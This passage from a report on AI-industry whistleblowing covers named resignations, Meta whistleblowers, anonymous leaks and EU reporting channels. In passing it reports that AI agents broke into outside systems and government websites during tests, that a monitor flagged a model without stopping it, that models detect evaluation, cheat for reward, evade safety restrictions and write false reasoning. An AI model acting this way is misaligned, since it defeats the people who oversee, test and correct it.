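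Only Leike's remark was a public statement. The other two reached the compilation third hand, through reporting by the journalist Karen Hao. All three were judgements about leadership or culture, though from people who had seen Altman's decisions up close. The watchdogs called for more responsible governance and public accountability. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

### Criticism from current employees

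In July 2025 two researchers at rival frontier developers criticised xAI, Musk's AI company, which had released its Grok 4 model without publishing any account of its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a departure from what other leading developers did, though he acknowledged problems with their practices too.

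Neither man was a whistleblower in Near and Miceli's sense, because neither had worked for the organisation he criticised. They had no inside information either, since anyone could see that the document was missing. But they knew what a normal safety report contains and that their own employers, despite their faults, produced one. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. On 20 August, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card with some results. The two researchers may have hastened this, but journalists and outside experts were making the same complaint.

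Criticising one's own employer is riskier. In October 2025 Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly to subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents) that the company's lawyers had issued to nonprofit critics in the Musk case. According to AIWI, more than seven organisations received subpoenas demanding their communications with Musk, information about their funding and their deliberations over SB 53. The recipients included the Midas Project, which had helped compile "The OpenAI Files". One nonprofit lost its insurance coverage.

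Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Achiam responded on X that this "doesn't seem great", and said he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and should not become a frightening power.

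Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Encode denied taking money from him. A company in litigation is entitled to find out whether its opponent is paying for outside support, but it does not obviously need messages about a state bill to do so. Demanding correspondence with former employees could also expose people who had sought advice in confidence.

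Calvin had already published the facts, so Achiam disclosed nothing new. He added the view of a senior insider, and he thought that voicing it might end his career. OpenAI is not known to have punished him or withdrawn the subpoenas in response. In February 2026 the company dissolved his seven-person team, whose work he said was wrapping up, and gave him the title of chief futurist. He left that July.

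In October 2026 Achiam again questioned his former employer, OpenAI, after it dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that he repeated his view that such staff should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the company had told the public too little about what the three had supposedly mishandled.

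### Meta's whistleblowers and the official routes

Three former Meta employees spoke out under their own names in September 2025. One of them, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued the company in federal court. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that WhatsApp was failing to stop attackers from taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day. He said he had repeatedly warned his managers and had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He had also complained to the SEC in November 2024 and to the Labor Department in January 2025. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

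Meta said it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and called his claims distorted. It also pointed out that the Labor Department had rejected his retaliation complaint. That decision weakens his account of why he lost his job, but it does not settle whether the engineers had the access he described, which access logs could establish.

The day after Baig sued, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality products, and Savage had led research on young users. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents with the help of Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had shaped or suppressed research so that the company would not have evidence of harm to children.

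Sattizahn said that during an interview in Germany, a teenager told researchers that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager had the recording and notes deleted. Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the wider allegations a false narrative built from a few selected examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. Both accounts of the deletion could be true, because a lawful deletion could also have been convenient for Meta. The documents matter more, because they could show what the lawyers told researchers to avoid asking.

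Sattizahn told the senators that Meta would not change unless Congress forced it to. Senators from both parties used the hearing to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms legal duties towards children. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

The law explains much of the difference in routes. Baig could argue that Meta was breaking a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and misleading its shareholders about security. US law has special rules on children's data, and a Senate committee was already investigating Meta's treatment of young users. For each complaint, an official body had a duty to follow it up or an interest in doing so. When Adler called the race to build AGI a dangerous gamble, he was not accusing anyone of breaking a rule, and no US agency had the job of deciding whether he was right.

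The kind of evidence also mattered. Investigators can use internal documents and access logs, while someone giving a general warning wants to persuade as many readers as possible. Baig could also bring a personal claim to court because Meta had dismissed him, whereas Adler had left by choice. When an OpenAI matter involved identifiable legal duties, as with the nonprofit's control, former staff used official routes as well.

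### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

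This could be a serious allegation about a company that presents itself as unusually careful. But Sharma did not say which values or decisions he meant, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic skipped a safety test or whether he was describing the ordinary frustrations of work. He planned to study poetry, and asked nothing specific of the company or any government. Anthropic thanked him for his research, pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, and announced no change.

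Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned two days later in an essay in the *New York Times*. She objected to the advertisements OpenAI had begun testing in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, creating what she called an "archive of human candor", and she feared that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit it. OpenAI promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules, but she compared the company with Facebook, which had weakened its early promises about privacy as its advertising business grew.

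She suggested several alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could subsidise free access for everyone else. If OpenAI kept the advertisements, it could accept binding independent oversight of how it uses personal data. Or an independent trust or cooperative could control that data, with a legal duty to act in users' interests. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

Hitzig proposed changes to company governance, though a legislature could require some of them. She did not claim that OpenAI was already breaking its promises. Her forecast is easier to test than most warnings about AI, since researchers can compare OpenAI's future conduct with the rules it published in 2026.

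### Jacob Coxon and the slowdown debate

Coxon's posts of 8 September 2026 reached far more people than any earlier resignation. They had more than 115 million views by the next day, when Coxon gave an interview to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon had worked in the industry for three years but at Anthropic for only four months, and left two months before any Anthropic equity vested. This makes it hard to argue that the warning was meant to raise Anthropic's value, though Coxon still held equity in OpenAI.

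In the interview Coxon said that, to Coxon's knowledge, Anthropic had not compromised safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Coxon added that AI models now commonly detect when researchers are testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. Developers had already reported this publicly.

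Coxon's claim in the posts that both companies were acting irresponsibly was therefore a judgement about racing to build self-improving AI, not a report of a hidden breach. Stanciuc (2026) explained the argument in more detail in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate given the pressure around it. In Coxon's view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

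Coxon's most direct request was for other AI researchers to think about the consequences of their work and consider using "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. The request appealed to their bargaining power. Coxon did not specify which conditions to demand or set out a law for governments to pass.

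Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Four days after the posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

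Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described the rest of the month in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model. On 29 September President Trump, who had earlier dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. Participating companies agreed to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills to a vote.

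Coxon's posts were not the only possible cause of these developments. The day before they appeared, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Throughout September, companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case. Those incidents explain the training pause more directly than a resignation at a rival does. California's governor signed two bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September, too soon for Coxon to have influenced their contents.

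Coxon probably made it easier for Amodei and Altman to call for a slowdown, and harder for politicians to ignore the subject. If the two companies give outside evaluators the access they promised, the evaluators will be able to look for the kind of problem that Coxon feared but had not seen.

### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) and other outlets. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

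Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He accepted that this had worked for earlier products, but argued that it guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as the models become more powerful. He thought his former colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that they rushed from one launch to the next without enough care.

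Robinson supported this with examples, which *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes in the most detail. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff manually ended the training run two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown.

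He had two main proposals. AI companies should learn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. They should also develop the science needed to make sure models choose safely even when nobody is watching, before building much stronger systems. He believed the pressure for this had to come from outside the companies. But he also argued that new rules and laws would not be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

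Those two positions are in some tension. Regulators license nuclear plants and airlines, inspect them and investigate their accidents, and the habits Robinson admires developed under that supervision, not through culture alone. His point is more convincing as a warning about paperwork. A law can require a safety report, but Robinson had overseen a dozen without being satisfied that the company was careful enough.

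OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that the company was also tightening security in its research systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that week after it failed safety tests, which supports the company's claim that it will hold a model back. But the pause in training a few days earlier supports Robinson, because it came only after agents had reached government websites.

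Some readers attacked his motives. Commenters quoted by 凤凰网 suggested that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That is reasonable to ask of someone giving a judgement, but it matters little to the claim about the alarm, which could be checked against the logs.

### Sorting the facts from the warnings

Most of these people mixed facts with judgements. The table lists the main facts and judgements separately and shows whether the facts were new to the public.

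| Speaker | Facts that evidence could settle | Judgements and forecasts | New facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Results of a 2021 review of erotic content | The race to AGI is a reckless gamble; OpenAI has not earned trust on mental health | Some |
| Twelve former OpenAI staff | What leaders told employees about nonprofit control | Losing that control would betray the mission | Some |
| Staff quoted in "The OpenAI Files" | Few in the remarks quoted here | Altman is unsuited to lead; safety came second to products | Few |
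| Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks | xAI published no safety report for Grok 4 | The release was irresponsible | No |
| Joshua Achiam | None beyond Calvin's account | The subpoenas were wrong | No |
| Attaullah Baig | Engineers' access to data; number of hijacked accounts | WhatsApp neglected security | Yes |
| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage | Lawyers' instructions; deleted research | Meta will not change unless forced | Yes |
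| Mrinank Sharma | None specific | The world is in peril; values give way to pressure | No |
| Zoë Hitzig | The introduction of advertisements | Advertising will erode OpenAI's promises | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Racing to superintelligence could kill everyone | Few |
| David Robinson | The delayed shutdown; no colleagues with experience in high-risk industries | OpenAI's culture is too careless for stronger models | Some |

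Only the Meta whistleblowers relied mainly on new facts. The AI safety staff disclosed fewer, and their most specific disclosures often concerned past events or described what was missing. Confidentiality agreements are one likely reason. Another is that people such as Coxon objected to what the companies were openly trying to build and were not accusing their employer of hiding an incident, so a secret document would have added little to their argument.

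The companies also found warnings easier to accept than factual allegations. Hubinger could say publicly that Coxon was correct and keep working at Anthropic, and Altman could endorse a slowdown, because neither was admitting to a specific failure. Meta disputed the factual allegations against it one by one. But a factual complaint can be much easier to resolve. xAI answered the complaint about its missing report by publishing one, while it is hard to say what would have satisfied Sharma.

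A law against retaliation would have helped few of the staff who spoke out about AI safety, since most had chosen to leave. It mattered more to them whether their exit agreements let them criticise the company. Such a law would be more useful to someone in Baig's position, who reports a problem while still employed, or to a colleague of Robinson's who has seen the same alarm go unanswered and wants to keep the job.

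Whether reporting a fact leads to action also depends on the rules in force at the time. In July 2025, Barak and Marks could only appeal to industry custom, because no US law required xAI to publish a safety report. SB 53 has required one from large developers since January 2026, so an employee who noticed the same omission today could report a violation to the California attorney general.

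## Unnamed staff who went to the press

Many employees who take a safety concern outside their company talk to a journalist who agrees not to name them. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, and judged that 16 related to AI safety. It published summaries of those 16 alongside six named cases, which go back to 2018, and concluded that anonymous reporting had become far more common. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the six named cases don't include Adler, Baig or the Meta researchers who testified to the Senate in 2025.

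### AIWI's sixteen cases

According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, the nonprofit searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies. It found more than 70 and narrowed them to those about AI safety or frontier developers. It wrote its summaries from public material such as news articles, company documents and congressional records, and did not ask the companies to comment. The anonymous cases are therefore mostly summaries of press coverage, and each is only as reliable as the articles it draws on.

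Seven of the 16 cases involve OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI's own summary lists six for OpenAI and five for xAI, which would leave two cases without a company. The table lists all 16 and shows which are safety disclosures by AI company staff. "Partly" means staff were among the sources but safety was only part of the story, or a debatable part.

| Date | Company | Subject | Sources | Safety disclosure by staff? |
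|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | OpenAI | Altman's alleged lies to the board | Over 250 interviews, some with named people | Partly |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Less time for safety tests | Eight people familiar with the tests | Yes |
| Apr 2025 | xAI | Government use of Grok to monitor federal workers | Nearly 20 people, including federal employees | No |
| May–Aug 2025 | Meta | A delayed model and flattering benchmark results | Engineers | Partly |
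| May and Jul 2025 | xAI | Changes to Grok's instructions that led to extremist replies | Employees, and a company letter to lawmakers | Yes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | xAI | A Pentagon contract awarded without the usual vetting | A former Pentagon official and defence analysts | No |
| Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Delays to the Stargate data centre project | Three people involved | No |
| Aug 2025 | Meta | Chatbot rules on children | One employee | Yes |
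| Sep 2025 | xAI | Child sexual abuse material | Over 30 workers | Yes |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoenas to nonprofit critics | Nonprofit leaders, Achiam and unnamed people | No |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | Limits on economic research | Four people | Partly |
| Jan 2026 | Anthropic | Dispute with the Pentagon over military use | Six people, including officials | No |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Sexual content as a growth strategy for Grok | More than half a dozen former employees | Yes |
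| Feb 2026 | xAI | Departure of half the founding team | Current and former staff | Partly |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Closure of the Mission Alignment team | Insiders | Partly |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | The tool for tracing leaks | One person | No |

Only five entries clearly qualify, and three of those concern xAI. Several of the others are about governments or business. The federal employees, for example, were blowing the whistle on the government, not xAI. They described how DOGE, the government cost-cutting team then led by Musk, reportedly used Grok to search staff messages for anti-Trump remarks.

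AIWI also lists what it says each story led to, and some of these claims give the stories too much credit. It says the reports about Meta's delayed model led to a fall of about 3.2 percent in the share price, the hiring of a new AI chief and about 600 layoffs. All of these could have had many other causes.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published on 11 April 2025, drew on eight people familiar with the company's tests. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. They had only days for o3, a more capable model that OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and that the testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety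 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the approach "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That may well be true, and the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough a test is. Two of the testers' claims in AIWI's summary are harder to answer. They said that some dangerous capabilities in the older model were found only two months into testing, after a test of a few days would have ended. They also said that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. Automation cannot fix this, because a test of an earlier version may miss anything the model learned afterwards.

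Unnamed sources had made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that OpenAI staff were given nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch (Fortune, 2024). AIWI adds that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had worked with OpenAI, corroborated the 2025 account. This made the account easier to believe, because METR could speak openly about its own work.

AIWI says the report led to scrutiny in Congress and changed the debate about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But no US law set a minimum period for testing a model, so no regulator could accuse the company of breaking such a law.

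### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described a 200-page internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let the chatbots give false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to AIWI, an anonymous employee disclosed the document.

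Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that it had removed the passages about flirting with children before the story was published, after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023. In a new letter after the leak, his office treated the late revision as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety.

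Officials acted quickly. On 15 August the Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land. On 25 August 44 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The Tennessee Attorney General presented the letter as a response to the revelation that Meta had approved sexualised roleplay with children as young as eight (*Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). The signatories warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it", 404 Media reported. AIWI also lists a Senate investigation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and an overhaul of Meta's chatbot rules for teenagers.

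Texas also opened an investigation of Meta on 18 August, but not because of the leak. It concerned privacy and misleading claims about mental health services.

### Child abuse material at xAI

Business Insider published its report on xAI in September 2025, after speaking to more than 30 current and former workers. Many of them were annotators, who review a chatbot's conversations and label them for training. AIWI's summary implies that everyone interviewed described requests for child sexual abuse material, but Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* says that only 12 had encountered sexually explicit material, including such requests. Some said that Grok had produced abuse material itself, and one worker quit because there was so much of it.

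xAI had designed Grok to be provocative, with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes and a female avatar that undressed on command. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Business Insider that a company that allows some explicit content faces more grey areas than one that refuses it all. Other AI companies were also struggling to keep out abuse material. But xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, according to AIWI, while other companies filed about 67,000 that involved AI. That gap is striking, though the figures are for the year before the story and do not show what xAI did about the material its workers saw in 2025.

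AIWI says the report triggered criminal investigations in France and Malaysia and regulatory action elsewhere. The timing suggests that governments were instead responding to images Grok later posted on X. In December, xAI's image editing tools became available to anyone with an X account. Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41 percent of them were sexualised images of women. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in response to the images. In France, three ministers alerted prosecutors to illegal content on X, as Fortune (2026) reported in early January. The workers had given a warning more than three months earlier, but governments acted once the public could see the problem.

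Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Insiders blamed management instead. A source told KEYT that staff at X had consistently raised concerns internally and with Musk. In February, former employees provided internal documents for The Washington Post's article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people the newspaper interviewed said that xAI's safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

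French police raided xAI's offices within days of that article, and AIWI lists the raid as one of the article's consequences. The article is unlikely to have caused the raid, because ministers had gone to the prosecutors a month earlier, but the documents may have helped investigators establish what managers knew.

### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do (summarised by Landymore). At least two members of the economic research team had left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who departed in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in an internal farewell message that the team was torn between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

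Cunningham wrote that message to colleagues, and the unnamed sources described it to WIRED, so he became the person publicly associated with a disclosure that others made. METR's profile *Tom Cunningham* lists him as a member of its technical staff, working on AI capabilities and evaluation methods.

OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research. An outside economist was unconvinced and told WIRED that the company published work that glorified its own technology. Both sides could be right, because a larger team can publish more papers and still hold back the awkward ones. The best test would be a list of the studies OpenAI considered and dropped, with the reasons, but the public has no such list.

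This is the least clear safety case of the four. Most AI whistleblowing proposals are meant for other kinds of danger than job losses, and a company may choose what research to publish. But governments planning for unemployment might rely on OpenAI's figures and would want to know if the company had selected them. AIWI reports bad publicity for OpenAI but no action by any authority.

### The fears about unreleased models

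The most recent large disclosure, in November 2026, falls outside AIWI's period. More than two dozen sources told Mills about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that had proved very hard to contain in tests. They described an argument about what to do next. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only limited products built on them, for example in science or mathematics. Others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

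They attributed part of the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is also better at earning the reward by cheating, and may get around a safety restriction if that raises its score. One researcher feared that if developers made models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully".

Company leaders had already said similar things in public. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. These statements make the general fear credible but do less to confirm the specific claims, such as the one that the most advanced models sometimes wrote a false version of their reasoning. Mills cited no internal document and did not say how often this happened or in which tests.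 Some of the sources were outside the two companies, so it is also unclear how many had worked with the models. The replies that Mills quoted did not dispute the accounts.

If the companies keep their strongest models internal, the public will depend even more on insiders like these, who have so far provided descriptions but no documents.

### Why the leaked document moved officials faster

Forty-four attorneys general acted within 11 days of the Reuters story. The main government response came more than three months after the Business Insider story and followed a flood of public images. Both stories concerned children and sexual content, so the subject alone does not explain the difference.

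Officials can use a leaked document without having to find a witness and decide whether to believe them. Once Meta had confirmed that the rules were genuine, the attorneys general could quote them without knowing who had leaked them. When a worker describes an illegal image that Grok produced, xAI can call it a fault that it is trying to fix. Meta could not easily say that about its rules, because they recorded a decision that its own lawyers had approved.

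Reuters' reporting on Meta drew on both a document and unnamed sources. Two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Common Dreams repeated the allegation and noted that Meta had no comment on it. Meta had to respond to the document, however, because refusing to comment would have looked like confirmation.

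The xAI workers could not have brought equivalent proof of what they had seen, because possessing child abuse images is a crime. They might have shared training instructions or internal messages about how to handle such images. The former employees who spoke to The Washington Post did provide documents, but the investigations had already begun by then.

Officials were also quick to use the leaked document partly because Meta's chatbots had already drawn their attention. *If You Harm Kids, You Will Answer, Attorneys General Say* (Mobley, 2025) reports that the Wall Street Journal had covered sexual roleplay by the chatbots months before the leak, and that two senators had demanded answers from Meta in April. The attorneys general cited the Journal's reporting as well as Reuters'.

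A document is also of little use if no official has authority over its subject. WIRED's sources had an internal memo by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to AIWI, but no official action followed. Attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and often bring cases about children, but none is responsible for making a company publish its economic research.

### What anonymity costs

Journalists know who their anonymous sources are, so they can check where they work and compare their accounts. Readers have to trust that this happened. They usually cannot tell whether eight people saw a problem separately or heard about it from the same colleague. Details can also change as others repeat the story. AIWI, for example, reported 12 workers' accounts as more than 30, a mistake that a named witness could have corrected.

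The bigger drawback of anonymity is that investigators can't question the source after the article is published. Senators could question Sattizahn and Savage about Meta's research, and Meta could answer them point by point, but nobody in Congress could ask the o3 tester which tests OpenAI had shortened or what they might have caught. A company that wanted to fix the problem couldn't ask either. The investigation can go no further than the article unless the sources return to the journalist.

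Unnamed sources can strengthen their accounts by handing over documents, but this puts them at greater risk. If an article quotes a document, the company can search its files for the passage, and OpenAI reportedly built its leak-tracing tool to match published articles with internal files. Paraphrasing the document protects the source better, but leaves officials with only a description of it.

A safer way to support an anonymous claim is to say where outsiders can check it. The xAI story cited figures on reports of child abuse material, which did not depend on any worker's memory. The sources on unreleased models could likewise name the test that a model evaded, so that a legislator or outside evaluator could ask for the results.

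### Why two organisations count differently

The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index reported "no known whistleblower or retaliation incidents publicly reported" at OpenAI or Anthropic. The finding covered part of AIWI's period, from the index's previous edition in July 2025 to 8 November, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Differences in dates explain most of the apparent conflict. AIWI's only Anthropic case began in January 2026. The report on OpenAI's safety tests came out before the period the institute covered, and the one on economic research came out after it. The two remaining entries, both about OpenAI, concern the subpoenas and the delays to Stargate. Neither is an anonymous safety disclosure by staff.

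The remaining differences come from definitions. AIWI looks for press stories about safety or leadership at a frontier developer, and accepts almost anyone with inside knowledge as a source, including government officials. The Future of Life Institute grades whether employees can raise concerns without fear. Its evidence includes documented whistleblowing cases, restrictive agreements, leaks of safety information and departures over safety. Subpoenas to outside critics do not fit neatly into that list, but Achiam's public objection to them arguably belonged there as a sign of how freely staff could dissent.

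The institute also applied its definition unevenly. Its winter edition included an anonymous leak about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. It omitted two more serious stories from the same months, the Reuters story about Meta and the Business Insider story about child abuse material. It also listed, under Google, a lawsuit by a former director who alleged retaliation for reporting a supervisor's drunkenness. The case is whistleblowing by most definitions, but it is unrelated to AI safety.

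The July 2026 edition repeated the finding on OpenAI in its recap and added the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister. It did not mention the economic research or the leak-tracing tool, though both stories had appeared well before its new cut-off in June. AIWI supported the institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations could fairly easily agree on a shared list that recorded who the source was, what the disclosure concerned and whether anyone suffered for it.

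Even a perfect list would be hard to interpret. The institute takes a low number of leaks as a sign of good practice, assuming that the company handles problems internally. But staff may also keep quiet because they expect the company to identify them. AIWI's anonymous set has seven cases from OpenAI and none from Google DeepMind, which could mean that DeepMind has fewer problems, handles them better, or has staff who are less willing to talk to reporters.

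## Where a report can go outside the company

An employee who does not trust the internal channels and does not want to go to a journalist can use a third-party channel, meaning a body outside the company that receives reports or advises the people who make them. The European Union opened one for AI in November 2025. In the United States, staff must choose among agencies that mostly exist for other purposes. Several nonprofits offer advice and lawyers. Since October 2026, independent evaluators have worked inside Anthropic.

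A channel needs four things to be of much use. It needs a secure way to receive reports, so that the company cannot intercept them or trace them to the sender. It needs staff who understand the reports. It has to protect the sender, by keeping their name confidential and, if the employer finds out anyway, through a law against retaliation. It also needs the power to demand records and make the company change what it is doing.

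Abra Ganz, an AI policy researcher, and Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, make similar demands in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide for legislators. They would also set deadlines for agencies to reply, because they think insiders stay quiet mainly out of a belief that nobody will act.

### The European AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, describe it in their guide as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

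According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the page that introduces the channel, a report involves these steps:

1. The person checks that they qualify. They need a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or AI systems that the AI Office supervises.
2. They write the report in any official EU language, attach supporting documents and decide whether to give their name.
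3. They submit it through a secure inbox.
4. The AI Office can send follow-up questions to the inbox, and the person can answer them while staying anonymous.
5. The person returns to the inbox for updates on the report's progress.

Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, as well as employees, as people with a professional connection. In its launch statement, which appears in EU Reporter's *Commission launches whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission promises certified encryption.

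Unlike an anonymous press source, a person who reports through the inbox can answer officials' follow-up questions. If the o3 tester had used the inbox, officials could have asked which tests OpenAI had shortened and then requested the records from the company.

Other people who think a company has broken the AI Act can use a separate form, but they must identify themselves and give contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. An employee who uses this form by mistake therefore reveals their identity to the AI Office.

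Since August 2026, the AI Office has also had powers that most other channels lack. To enforce the rules on general-purpose models, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so an employee whose company skipped a required evaluation can report a breach without having to show that the model was dangerous.

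But the tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. It is uncertain how much the AI Office could do about the unreleased models that worried Mills's sources, at least while the companies use them only internally.

Encryption does not prevent the company from guessing who reported it. If the AI Office asks about a particular test, the company will suspect that someone mentioned it, and perhaps only five people saw the results. Officials can make the source harder to guess by asking for a larger set of records, but the sender has to trust them to think of it.

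### Whom European law protects

The legal protection comes from the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which required every member state to pass a law protecting people who report certain breaches of EU rules. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. On its page about the AI tool, the Commission promises updates but does not mention a deadline.

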